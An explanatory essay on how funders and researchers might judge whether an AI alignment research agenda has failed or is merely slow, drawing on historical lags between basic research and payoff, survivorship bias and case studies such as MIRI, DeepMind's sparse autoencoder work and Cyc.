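# How long to wait before judging an AI alignment research agenda: lessons from lags between basic research and payoff

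## What it means to judge a research agenda too early or too late

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and also the research on that problem. The field is young for a science. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit and one of the first organisations in the field, turned to the problem around 2003, by its own account (2024), and most approaches that people now pursue are newer. Some have changed how companies train their models, while others have gone on for years without yet helping to align any AI system.

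Suppose a funder is deciding whether to renew its support for a ten-year-old research agenda. The researchers are capable, but nobody has yet used their results for the purpose that justified the grants. A researcher on the project faces much the same decision about the next five years of their career. Both should stop if the agenda has failed, but stopping may throw away something valuable if it is only slow. In year ten, it can be hard to tell which is the case. The history of science seems to offer guidance, since many ideas that people now rely on went unused for decades. How much it helps depends on what the agenda has to deliver, by when, and what counts as failure.

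### Terms

A research agenda is a line of work with a shared problem, shared methods and a stated route to usefulness. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a catalogue of agendas, presents this route as a "theory of change", a short account of how the work would reduce danger. The payoff of an agenda is the first use of a result for the purpose that justified the research. A theorem that other theorists admire does not count as a payoff, and neither does a commercial use if the purpose was safety. The payoff lag is the number of years between a stated starting point and the payoff. The starting point has to be stated because different starting points give different lags for the same idea.

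Funders can rarely wait for the payoff before they decide, so they look for earlier evidence. *Selling Science*, a game-theoretic study of research funding, models a program officer who must either renew a project or fund a different one. The officer may first pick a "waypoint", a step toward the desired outcome, and see whether the project reaches it. An intermediate result is more demanding than a waypoint because it must be a finding, short of the payoff, that the agenda predicted and a rival would not have expected.

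*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an account by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, shows why the difference matters in practice. In 2024 the team worked on sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a neural network's internal activity as a long list of candidate concepts, only a few of them active at a time. The team found designs that reconstructed the activity more accurately, but could not tell how useful the improvement was. It also predicted that classifiers built on these concepts would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which mostly proved false. The accuracy gains were waypoints, while the classifier prediction would have been an intermediate result if it had come true. The team learned more from its failure than from the accuracy gains.

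An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI reaches a named level of capability. Informed people disagree widely about timelines, even within one organisation. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023 on when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) would arrive, the median answer was nine years and one person's was 52 years. The research organisation Forethought, in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), therefore treats early and late arrival as separate scenarios, each with its own probability and sensible strategy. The deadline is the date after which an alignment result would come too late for anyone to use, and it may differ from the date AGI arrives. Developers need time to adopt a result, which makes the deadline earlier, while an international halt to AI development,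 which MIRI now campaigns for, would make it later.

Four agendas make useful test cases. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of which outputs are better. *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt (2025)* classifies it under teaching models human-aligned objectives. Debate has two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that people can supervise work they could not evaluate directly. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer neural networks by finding the internal parts that produce a given behaviour. Agent foundations, MIRI's main focus from 2013, looks for a mathematical account of what it means for a system to have goals and reason about a world that contains it.

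### Two errors and who pays for them

The funder in year ten can abandon an agenda that would have worked, or continue one that never will.

Biomedicine has well-known cases in which reviewers nearly stopped valuable work by judging research too early. The Good Science Project, which collects such cases, recounts how reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were "unequivocally negative" about a geneticist's plan for gene targeting, a way of altering a chosen gene. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. He would have lost his funding without strong data within four years, but he got the data, and in 1984 the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored them. Patrick Brown's 1992 proposal for microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once, received the worst score he had ever seen on a grant. These cases show that expert reviewers make this error, but not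 how often. They came to light only because the researchers went ahead regardless, and a mistaken rejection that a researcher obeys usually leaves no evidence that it was mistaken.

For the same reason, dropping a good agenda does almost no harm to the reviewers who drop it. It harms the people who would have used the result and, in alignment, possibly everyone who has to live with the AI systems that the agenda would have made safer. Continuing a hopeless agenda uses up the funder's money and years of researchers' work, which could have gone to other agendas. MIRI made this point about its own stalled work in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), where it said that the time staff spent trying to rescue the work took away from their search for better plans.

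The money involved can be modest. MIRI's total spending ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year between 2019 and 2023, according to its end-of-year update (2024). Researchers are probably scarcer than money. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update guessed that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original line of attack on the alignment problem. That number depends on what counts as original, but if it is even roughly right, judging too early and judging too late both do more harm in alignment than in a large science. An agenda that continues after it has failed can tie up a noticeable fraction of the people capable of starting a new one, and a promising agenda that loses its funder may end because there may be no second laboratory to continue it.

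DeepMind's team thinks that many researchers persist too long on unproductive threads. It advises them to set a time limit on open-ended exploration, about two weeks in its own case, and then check for signs of progress. This limit applies to a thread within a project, not to a whole agenda. Economists have made a similar suggestion. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024), a theoretical paper on when to abandon a project, cites McCardle and colleagues as observing that searches often last longer than looks optimal and proposing an "alarm clock" to end them on time.

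The paper's model gives a reason to distrust a fixed deadline. In it, each failure carries information about the chances of later success, and the researcher adjusts the intensity of the search in response. An outsider who sees the failures but not the learning may conclude that the search has gone on too long when continuing is the best policy. This result assumes an idealised searcher who draws the right lesson from every failure, whereas real researchers are also influenced by their reputations and attachments. It still suggests asking the researchers behind the ten-year-old agenda what their failures have taught them and what they now do differently, because the model does not support continuing if they have no answer.

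An agenda can also fail without anyone having judged it too early or too late. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the organisation's research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. That is coherent, because whether a bet was good depends on the odds at the time, and long shots mostly lose. But anyone can say the same of any failed project afterwards, so the defence is convincing only if someone wrote down the odds and the signs of failure beforehand.

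### The argument from history

DeepMind's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and that limiting themselves to ten-year plans would have made their work worse. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update gave an example from physics. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they supposed light to travel, and Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity without taking the last step. On this view, a field can look stuck until someone finds the right concepts, and then move quickly.

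Neither commenter claims that every old agenda deserves more time. But remarks like theirs often serve as support for a more general argument, which runs as follows:

1. Many ideas that became important waited decades before they paid off.
2. This agenda has waited less time than those ideas did.
3. So it is too early to call this agenda a failure.

The first premise is true, and anyone can check the second after choosing a starting point. But the conclusion also assumes that this agenda resembles the ideas that succeeded after a long delay, and it could differ from them in three ways.

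People who cite long waits take their examples from ideas that eventually worked and leave out the ideas that waited just as long and never did. Historians would have famous late successes to write about whether five or fifty in every hundred ideas without a payoff at year ten went on to succeed. A funder who has read only about the successes therefore cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

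The reason for a delay also matters. Backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, took time to pay off partly because it needed faster computers and more data. Other ideas are delayed because nobody understands them, and some never pay off because they are wrong. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a search that could not succeed, so it is an awkward example for anyone who argues for patience.

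Nobody needed the theory of evolution by a particular date, but alignment researchers may need their results before AI systems reach some level of capability. If good ideas commonly take forty years to produce results, then ten years without any is little evidence that an agenda is wrong. It also means that the agenda will probably arrive too late if the deadline is fifteen years away. The longer the lags in the historical record, the stronger both points become. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* proposes that capable AI systems could solve the deadline problem by taking over agendas that people leave unfinished.

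### Three verdicts

Even a repaired version of the argument would settle less than its users hope, because people who say an agenda has failed may mean that its central idea is false, that the idea is not worth more money now, or that it cannot produce useful results in time.

A critic might say that a research agenda is false, that it isn't worth more money, or that it will come too late, and each claim needs different evidence. To show that an idea is false, the critic needs a failed prediction or an argument that the idea could not work. Ten years with few results are weak evidence, since ideas that are true but hard can also go years with few results. To show that the agenda isn't worth more money, the critic must compare it with whatever else the money could buy. The claim that it will come too late rests on estimates of the work remaining and the deadline, and a person can accept both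 while believing every theorem the agenda has produced. The historical argument that basic research often takes a long time to pay off, if it works at all, answers the claim that the agenda is false, so a funder can accept it fully and still want to spend the money elsewhere.

Philosophers of science discuss the funder's question as one of pursuitworthiness. *Scientific Promise* (2026) uses the word for whether scientists should perform an experiment, as distinct from whether they can, but concedes that the distinction is not always sharp in practice. The question comes up again when scientists consider ending the work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists reasons for stopping a research programme, several of which can apply whether or not the idea is true. For example, further experiments would teach too little, or the risk and expense exceed the expected benefit.

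MIRI's 2020 update is a rare case of an organisation judging its own research while keeping the decision about resources separate from the question of whether the ideas were right. In 2017 it had begun a largely unpublished effort to find new foundations, independent of the usual methods of machine learning, for AI that people could align. Three years later Nate Soares, a senior researcher there, wrote that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Part of the reason, he wrote, was that the field was working under a deadline and the project was moving too slowly to meet it. He did not judge whether the theory was right, because he could not tell whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the domain or the theory. Some colleagues stayed on to try to rescue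 the project.

By 2024 MIRI was saying that alignment research as a whole, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In its strategy update that year, MIRI had limited its pessimism to the case where policy fails to give researchers more time.

DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders mainly because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. The team still considered them a powerful tool for discovering unexpected things inside a model, and it could not rule out that the more ambitious aim of reverse-engineering whole networks would succeed with more time and investment. The possibility of AGI within two to five years, which the team takes seriously, also played a part, but the team would want quick feedback even if AGI were twenty years away.

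*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary in the online publication AI Frontiers, draws partly on the same decision. It attributes the agenda's failure to "a flawed foundational assumption", describes the returns from over a decade of work as roughly nonexistent, and recommends scaling down the resources. It argues that the assumption is false because complex systems do not reduce to simple mechanisms, while its case for cutting the budget rests mainly on the track record. Either argument could be right without the other. Showing that some networks contain findable mechanisms would not show that the search is worth funding, and poor returns are also what one would expect from a sound but very difficult idea. The commentary would let some exploration continue, which is more consistent with judging the agenda a poor use of money than with judging its premise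 false.

If an idea is false, its researchers should publish the reason and nobody should start again. If it is only impractical for now, someone should keep the notes in order and look again when the tools or the alternatives change, which can happen fast in this field. According to *The Story So Far*, a survey of interpretability methods on the blog Astral Codex Ten, hopes for mechanistic interpretability ran high in 2023, had collapsed by 2024–2025, and have since begun to revive. Part of the revival comes from newer methods that train one AI system to describe another's internal activity in plain English. A funder could therefore reasonably stand by a 2025 decision against sparse autoencoders and still reconsider the wider agenda.

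## Choosing where the lag begins and ends

Writers on medical research often repeat that evidence takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. If a funder used that figure to judge a ten-year-old alignment agenda, the agenda would seem to have seven years left. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) looked into where such figures come from and found 23 papers that quantified a delay between health research and its use. Few were comparable, because the papers timed different things between different points.

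Three of the sources they reviewed arrive at 17 years in different ways. Balas and Boren estimated the time from original research to use in practice by adding up other researchers' averages for individual stages. A team that included Grant traced chains of citations between papers on newborn care. Wratschko gave 17 years as the longest time from a drug's discovery to its sale, with an average of 12.

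Balas and Boren's total of 17 years is uncertain because one of the stages they added took anywhere from 6 to 13 years. Morris and colleagues calculate that allowing for this spread gives a range of 17 to 23 years.

The newborn-care figure has a different weakness. Grant's team traced the research papers behind five advances back through four "generations" of citation. These spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies' lungs stay open, and 21 years for parenteral nutrition, which feeds a patient through a vein. The span was 17 years for the other three. Both ends of this lag are publications, so it does not include the time hospitals took to adopt the advances. The team also chose to stop at four generations, and a fifth would have made every lag longer.

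Morris and colleagues wonder whether the agreement on 17 years is a coincidence. They suggest that citation indexes, archives and memories go back only a limited number of years, which would cap the lags anyone can measure and bring the averages closer together.

The choice of lag can change a funding decision. Wooding and Grant had earlier helped to estimate the returns on British research into cardiovascular disease. The health gains alone gave an estimated return of 9% a year with a lag of 17 years, 13% with a lag of 10 years and 6% with a lag of 25 years.

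The end of the lag is as hard to choose as the start. Only one study in the review measured the lag to the point when a treatment came into actual use. Others measured it to a publication or an official guideline, but doctors may adopt a treatment years after that or may already be using it. Measuring to first use has its own problem, because it would count lidocaine as a success. Doctors used lidocaine widely for 25 years to prevent complications after heart attacks, with no evidence that it worked. An AI developer could likewise adopt a safety method that does nothing, so anyone who reports a payoff in alignment should also say what evidence there is that the method works.

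### How far the start can move the answer

Studies that time other parts of the process report lags that differ by decades. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) started from medical studies with more than 1,000 citations each and worked back to the first description of the treatment. In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1991) asked large American manufacturers how long academic findings had taken to reach the market. In *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation*, McNamee and Ledley (2017) dated the growth of the research fields behind cancer drugs. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) measured how quickly scientific papers pick up citations.

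| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | First published description | Highly cited study | Medical treatments with studies highly cited in 1990–2004 | Median 24 years; middle half 14 to 44 |
| Mansfield | Last academic finding that the innovation needed | First commercial introduction | New products and processes of 76 US firms, 1975–85 | Mean 7.0 years; 4.2 to 9.8 by industry |
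| McNamee and Ledley | Point where publications in the field accelerate most | First approval of a drug | Cancer drugs designed around a known target, and biological drugs | Mean 44 years |
| McNamee and Ledley | Point where growth in publications slows most | First approval of a drug | The same drugs | Mean 14 years |
| Adams and colleagues | Publication of a scientific paper | Most frequent citation lag | Papers cited by US universities and firms | About 3 years; 3.3 between firms |

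Mansfield's average lag of seven years is short partly because of how he measured it. The firms in his study counted only products and processes that, without recent academic research, they would have developed at least a year later or not at all. "Recent" meant within 15 years of the product's launch, so the average excluded longer lags. Where an innovation depended on several findings, he measured the lag from the last of them. He acknowledged that the investment behind such findings may have extended over decades or centuries, and wrote that he was interested in the return on the final instalment.

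The 15-year limit may matter less than it seems, because an earlier study by Gellman had no such limit and still found an average lag of 7.2 years. But Gellman traced innovations to inventions conceived at universities, and much of the basic research is over by the time somebody has an invention. Both figures measure how long it takes to turn nearly complete knowledge into a product.

McNamee and Ledley start much earlier. They count the papers on a technology, such as monoclonal antibodies, and fit an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of the running total:

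Y = L / (1 + e^−(mx + b))

Here Y is the logarithm of the number of papers published so far, x is the year, L is the limit that Y approaches, and m and b set the curve's steepness and position. The "initiation" point is the year when the curve bends upwards most sharply (the maximum of its second derivative), and the "established" point is the year when it bends downwards most sharply (the minimum). For monoclonal antibodies, initiation falls around 1973–1975, when researchers learned to produce them from hybrid cells.

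The 44-year and 14-year averages apply to drugs whose designers needed to understand a biological target or protein. Researchers found other drugs by screening compounds for a useful effect, often without knowing how they worked. Regulators approved 68% of these before the field reached its established point, compared with 14% of the targeted and biological drugs. An idea may therefore pay off early if people can use it without understanding it. In alignment, a training method that works by trial and error could be used well before one that depends on a theory of what goes on inside the model.

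These averages come from very different samples, so the start point explains only part of the gap between them. *Timelines of translational science* (McNamee, Walsh and Ledley, 2017) allows a cleaner comparison. It covers drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2010 to 2014, and reports a median of 36 years from initiation to approval. Eder and colleagues had found a median of 22 years for first-in-class drugs, counting from the publication that described the drug's target or the first promising compound. Forty of Eder's drugs were in both samples. For those drugs and some close successors, the two starting dates differed by 12 years on average.

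The cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor shows how the difference arises. It seems natural to start the lag in the 1980s, when researchers identified the protein the drug acts on. The publication curve for that protein puts initiation in 1976, when geneticists were beginning to look for the location of the disease gene. Either date is defensible, and a historian could choose an even earlier one.

Papers that cite the same study can report different lags from it, and a reader who sees only one of them would have no reason to suspect this. Cockburn and Henderson examined the origins of 21 important drugs. Morris and colleagues give the average lag in that study as 28 years, McNamee and colleagues as 25, and McNamee and Ledley as 19. Each paper also describes what was measured slightly differently, with one referring to "enabling scientific research" and another to the publication of publicly funded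 discoveries.

All these product and treatment studies use backward tracing, which starts from successes and looks for their origins, so they cannot show how often ideas succeed. Measuring that requires following ideas from the start, as one study did with 101 promising papers.

### Distance from use

A field's lag also depends on where it sits between theory and application. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured this in 2017 with a citation network of 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research papers. Patents must cite the earlier work they build on, including any scientific papers. According to Kellogg Insight, a business school's research magazine, this let the two researchers trace basic research into inventions.

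Their measure, the citation distance D, counts the citations in the shortest chain linking a paper to a patent. If a patent cites a paper directly, the paper has D = 1. If no patent cites the paper but a D = 1 paper does, it has D = 2, and so on.

The mean delay between paper and patent was 6.66 years at D = 1 and 19.62 years at D = 6, or roughly two and a half extra years for each extra step. That is close to the three years that Adams and colleagues found for the most common citation lag, although the match is only approximate because one figure is a mean and the other is a mode. The similarity suggests that lags are long in theoretical fields because each group of researchers takes a few years to pick up the previous group's work, and there are more groups between theory and its users.

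Mathematics papers tend to be many steps from a patent, while computer science papers tend to be close to one. Within alignment, agent foundations is closer to mathematics and RLHF is closer to engineering. If the pattern carries over, a funder should expect agent foundations to take longer to pay off than RLHF, even if both ideas are equally sound, and it would be unfair to judge them after the same waiting period.

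The pattern may not carry over completely. A patent shows that somebody sought to protect an invention, but not that anyone used it, and an inventor can cite a paper without having needed it. The average delays also leave out papers that never connect to a patent. About 80 percent of papers with at least one citation do connect, but a link through five intermediate papers is weak evidence of how much the original contributed.

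### Research, engineering and deployment

Lags differ in which part of the work they cover. Perrons, Jaffe and Le (2020), in *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, describe three overlapping processes: producing knowledge, turning it into working technology, and bringing the technology to market. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly separates the time scales of research, engineering and deployment. Citation lags between scientific papers cover research. Mansfield's seven-year lag is mostly engineering, and Balas and Boren tried to include deployment as well in their 17-year figure.

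Medical lags may overstate the wait for alignment research, because new drugs need years of trials and regulatory review, while an AI developer can put a new training method into its next model. But trials and review can be a small part of the lag. For cancer drugs approved between 1990 and 2006, McNamee and Ledley report an average of 41 years from initiation to approval, of which trials and review together took about seven. Most of the other 34 years went on building up the science.

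A better reason to doubt that alignment will match these numbers is that lags change over time, and not always in the same direction. Mansfield's later survey, which covered 1986 to 1994, found a significantly shorter lag between academic research and products, according to the AcaWiki summary *Academic research and industrial innovation*. But in clean energy, Perrons and colleagues found that the average time between a scientific publication and its appearance in a patent had risen from about five years to about eight since the 1980s. If one field can change that much in a few decades, an average from pharmaceuticals is weak evidence about the pace of AI research, where experiments can run in days.

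### Which clock to use for an alignment agenda

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, tried to standardise the choice of dates. They gathered nearly 200 events that might mark progress from research to treatment, cut the list to around 130, and then to 11 that researchers could realistically use. They wanted events that had a clear date, were relevant to the delay and had generally available records. The list includes the submission of a funding proposal, the main publication of the findings and the first routine use in patients. Brian Potter had an AI model supply the dates for his 2026 estimates covering 166 inventions. This is quicker and makes a large sample practical, but the dates need checking before anyone relies on them, and the model still has to choose an event for each invention.

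The lag for an alignment agenda could plausibly start with the first paper, the first funded team or the first models that could be used to test the idea. If these came in 2014, 2018 and 2023, the agenda is about twelve, eight or three years old in late 2026, depending on which event starts the count. A critic and a supporter can therefore disagree about its age while both citing correct figures.

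The first paper is usually the easiest event to date, and it matches the starting point Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues used. Counting from it measures how long the idea has been available. But an idea can go years without anyone working on it, and those years reveal little about whether it would have worked. A thorough search can also nearly always find an earlier paper.

Counting from when the first team was funded gives a better measure of how much effort the idea has received, and suits a funder who wants to know what several years of salaries have bought. Hanney and colleagues use a similar starting point, the date a study's funding proposal was submitted. Counting from the first funded team can still mislead if the team was tiny. Two people working for eight years have had less chance to succeed than twenty working for the same time, so the number of researchers should be reported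 alongside the number of years.

Some ideas also cannot work without a complementary input from outside, such as computing power, data or a sufficiently capable model. The central claim of debate, for example, is hard to test until AI systems can argue a difficult case well. A lack of results before that point is weak evidence against the idea, however much was spent on research. Mansfield's rule of starting from the last necessary finding follows the same reasoning. For judging whether an idea is false, it seems fairest to start the lag when the last necessary input becomes available.

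Starting the lag when the necessary models exist is also the easiest choice to abuse. Supporters of a struggling agenda can always delay the start by saying that the models it needs do not exist yet. The remedy is to specify beforehand what a model must be able to do and which experiment will follow once one can. If such a model appears and the researchers then name a stricter requirement, the funder should still count from the date the model appeared.

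A later starting date is harder to justify for agent foundations. Much of its work is mathematics that people can do without any particular AI system, so the lag should generally start with the first funded team. If its supporters think progress depends on some missing tool, they should say which one.

McNamee and Ledley's established point is meant to mark when a field is ready to produce something, but a funder cannot use it for a young agenda. Their method finds the point only after growth has slowed, and it could not place one for fields still growing exponentially, such as synthetic biology. Many alignment agendas also have too few papers to fit a reliable curve.

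Once the funder has chosen when to start counting, any historical comparison has to start from a similar event. The imaginary agenda is three years old counting from the arrival of suitable models. The 44-year lag for cancer drugs is counted from an earlier stage, the takeoff of their research fields, so it shouldn't be compared with those three years. Mansfield's average of seven years is a closer comparison, and it gives the funder much less reason to be patient.

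## Counting the ideas that never paid off

Mansfield's average of seven years, like the longer medical lags, comes only from ideas that worked. The funder in year ten needs to know what share of ideas with no payoff after ten years ever get one.

Suppose historians trace 100 successful ideas back to their origins and find that 80 of them took more than ten years to pay off. If another 100 ideas had also gone ten years without paying off, and never did, then an idea at that stage had a 44% chance of succeeding (80 in 180). If there were 4,000 such failures instead of 100, the chance was about 2%. The historians would report the same lags in both cases because they looked only at successes. This is survivorship bias, the error of estimating from successes alone because nobody recorded the failures. Tracing more successes, or tracing them more carefully, does not remove the bias.

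A forward cohort includes the ideas that never paid off, because researchers choose a set of ideas based on what people knew at the start and then follow all of them. The drawback is that researchers must either wait decades for results or find old records that let them choose the ideas without being influenced by what happened later.

### The dispute over basic research

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense studied how much its research spending had improved its weapons. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of specialists searched 20 weapon systems and other major equipment for science and technology that earlier systems had lacked. They traced these contributions back to 710 documented "events", in which somebody had a new idea and tested it. About 91% were technology and 9% science. Only two events counted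 as undirected basic research, meaning work done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned the TRACES study (1968). Its researchers traced the origins of five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video tape recorder, as far back as the 1850s. They classed about 70% of the events they found as "non-mission" research, done for understanding without special regard to use.

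In 1976, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps took ten leading advances in treating heart and lung disease and, with the help of specialists, picked out 529 key papers behind them. About 41% of these papers reported work that had no clinical aim at the time.

*Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) left out much of the older science. Its teams compared each weapon with one in use 10 to 20 years earlier and didn't count the science the two had in common. They also ignored anything from before the end of the Second World War. Yet they found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 or more. A window of roughly two decades will therefore miss much of the undirected research, though it will catch most of the directed research. In TRACES, about 70% of the non-mission events came more than 20 years before the innovation.

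There is some evidence for the shorter window. Hindsight's events became less frequent towards the start of the window, which would be surprising if a lot of important work came just before it. But the teams had only about three months for each system, and older contributions are harder to trace.

The studies also defined their categories differently. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if its aim was to find the mechanism behind something, even when the subject was a disease, and by that definition about 62% of their key papers were basic. Hindsight's teams would have classed some such work as directed. Each TRACES team decided for itself what counted as non-mission. Every event had equal weight, so the transistor counted the same as a minor component.

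Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, notes that later critics challenged the methods and conclusions of Comroe and Dripps. One challenge came from Grant's team, whose newborn-care study supplied one of the 17-year figures. The team tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's 1976 work in another branch of medicine but judged the original method unrepeatable. It traced citations instead and classed between 2% and 21% of the underlying research as basic.

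Even if the critics had found nothing wrong, a funder could not have used any of these studies to work out how often basic research succeeds. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed Hindsight, acknowledged in the final report that his teams had studied only successes. He then assumed that research managed in other ways had failed at least slightly more often, because less of it had ended up in weapons, but his teams had followed no failed projects that could have tested this.

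Hindsight compared results with spending. Between 1945 and 1963, the Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion. The department had directly or indirectly supported 95% of the work that weapons designers used, compared with the roughly 60% expected if all research were equally useful to them. This is good evidence about whose research the designers used, but the figure would be the same even if most of the department's own projects had failed.

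### What happened to 101 promising findings

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, tracked failures as well as successes. They searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, for papers that clearly promised a new treatment or way to prevent disease. They found 101 and checked what had become of each by October 2002.

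Twenty-seven of the technologies had reached a published randomised trial, and 19 of those had at least one trial with a favourable result. Five were in licensed clinical use, and one was in wide use. Because the sample is small, the true rate of licensed use could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

Most of the losses came before any randomised trial, so the 5% does not estimate how many promises were true. It combines ideas that failed with ideas that nobody tried, and an idea can go untried without being weak. In stroke research, Ioannidis reports, 1,026 agents went through animal tests, and those that moved on to people had worked about as well in animals as those that did not. But Clinical Research News' *Ethicists Seek to Improve Risk/Benefit Estimates in Translational Trials* (2011) notes that stroke treatments of this type have consistently failed in randomised trials, so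 if the agents left behind resembled the ones that went forward, they would probably have failed too.

Industry involvement was the best predictor of a trial. When one of a paper's authors worked in industry, testing in people came about eight times faster (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Ioannidis, in *Materializing research promises* (2004), suggests that companies mostly develop research they have been part of from the beginning. Companies may also have joined the projects that already looked most practical, in which case their involvement was partly a sign of a good prospect. Ioannidis also suggests that the overall rate was low because basic scientists often made their claims too early, based on an oversimplified picture of disease.

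The five licensed uses are a minimum, because the researchers followed each paper for about 19 to 24 years, no longer than the 24-year median lag in their later study of successful treatments. If the 101 papers followed the same pattern, perhaps half of their eventual successes were still to come in 2002.

On the other hand, technologies with no published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to get one afterwards. This is the cohort's most useful result for a funder in year ten, and it suggests that late successes would be few. But follow-up lasted only another decade or so. If a new technique made a 1980 promise testable in 2010, that promise would still count as a failure. The result also concerns the first test in people, not the payoff. It is a reason to worry about an agenda that nobody has tried out after ten years, but a much weaker reason to worry about one that has passed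 some early tests and is not yet in use.

### What another year of neglect means

Citation records let researchers follow far more than 101 papers. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, looked for "sleeping beauties", papers that get few citations for years and then attract many. He also counted the papers that continued to get few citations, so his figures show what share of rarely cited papers later attracted many.

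Excluding self-citations, 989,205 physics papers had no citations in their first five years, and 52 of these averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. Of the 555,276 papers with no citations for ten years, three did so. The chance of reaching that citation rate fell roughly tenfold, from about 1 in 19,000 after five uncited years to 1 in 185,000 after ten.

In earlier work, van Raan had found that the chance of a deeply neglected paper waking falls as a power law:

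P(s) ∝ s^−a

Here s is the number of years of neglect and a sets how steeply the chance falls. The two physics figures imply that a is about 3.3, but this estimate is very rough because it depends on three papers. With that value, a sixth year of neglect lowers the chance by about 45%, an eleventh by 27% and a twenty-first by 15%. Under an exponential decline, every year would lower it by the same percentage.

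Each further year without attention is therefore a bad sign, but a weaker one than the year before. That is a poor reason to carry on, since the eleventh year costs as much as the sixth and has a much smaller chance of success.

The decline is gentler for papers that were not completely ignored. Among physics papers that averaged at most one citation a year, the chance of waking was about 1 in 600 after five years and 1 in 2,100 after ten. These figures imply that an eleventh such year lowers the chance by only about 16%. Most alignment agendas that funders consider have some readers, so this slower decline is probably the better guide. But it only describes the chance of attracting citations, and an agenda can be widely cited without helping to align AI systems.

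### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc is a long-running AI project with a forecast on record. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Texas. AI programs of the time failed on problems outside their speciality, and Lenat thought this was because they lacked common-sense knowledge, such as the fact that a person cannot be in two places at once. His team planned to spend about ten years writing such knowledge by hand as formal rules, after which Cyc was supposed to be able to learn much of the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

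There were serious reasons for patience. Writers leave common sense out of books because they assume readers have it, so people had to enter it by hand. And the collection might be of little use until it was nearly complete, in which case weak results before then were to be expected.

People can use that second argument to excuse any disappointment unless someone specifies how much knowledge is enough. Lenat did so in 1986, when he estimated how many rules Cyc would need. In 1995 he reported that Cyc held about a million handwritten axioms, but people still had to enter most of its knowledge. If one of those axioms is roughly equivalent to a rule in the 1986 estimate, Cyc had about four times as many as his target, and the change he predicted still hadn't happened.

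The project went on anyway. Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold products based on Cyc, and the collection grew to tens of millions of rules. These sales do not count as the payoff, because the project's justification was a system that could go on learning by itself. In 2023, the year he died, Lenat argued in a paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that Cyc's explicit reasoning could help make large language models trustworthy. By then those models had absorbed a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, a source the Cyc team had thought could not supply it.

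### Choosing a comparison class

A funder cannot learn from Cyc alone how often long projects fail. A critic who cites it because it failed makes the same mistake as a supporter who cites neural networks because they succeeded. To estimate the agenda's chances, a funder needs a comparison class made up of earlier ideas that resembled it at the start, whatever happened to them later.

The number of ideas that never paid off depends on what counts as success. Weber (2013), in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, used a looser test than the 2003 cohort study: whether a chain of citations led from a paper on cells or animals to one that dealt only with people. He points out that such a chain does not show that a treatment reached patients. Clinical Research News reports a stricter measure from the ethicists London and Kimmelman, the share of highly promising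 cancer products that reach clinical use.

| Comparison class | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 101 promising papers, after about 20 years | A randomised trial | 27% |
| The same papers | A trial with a favourable result | 19% |
| The same papers | Licensed use | 5% |
| The same papers | Wide use | 1% |
| Papers on cells, animals or both (Weber) | Citations lead to a paper on people only | 20–39% |
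| Highly promising cancer products (Clinical Research News) | Clinical use | 5% |
| Physics papers uncited for five years (van Raan) | At least five citations a year over the next two years | 0.005% |

The match between the two 5% figures should offer little reassurance. It may be a coincidence, because one figure starts from laboratory findings and the other from products, which are usually further along. Ahmadpoor and Jones tested whether any chain of citations linked a paper to a patent, and that test would give a far higher share than any in the table.

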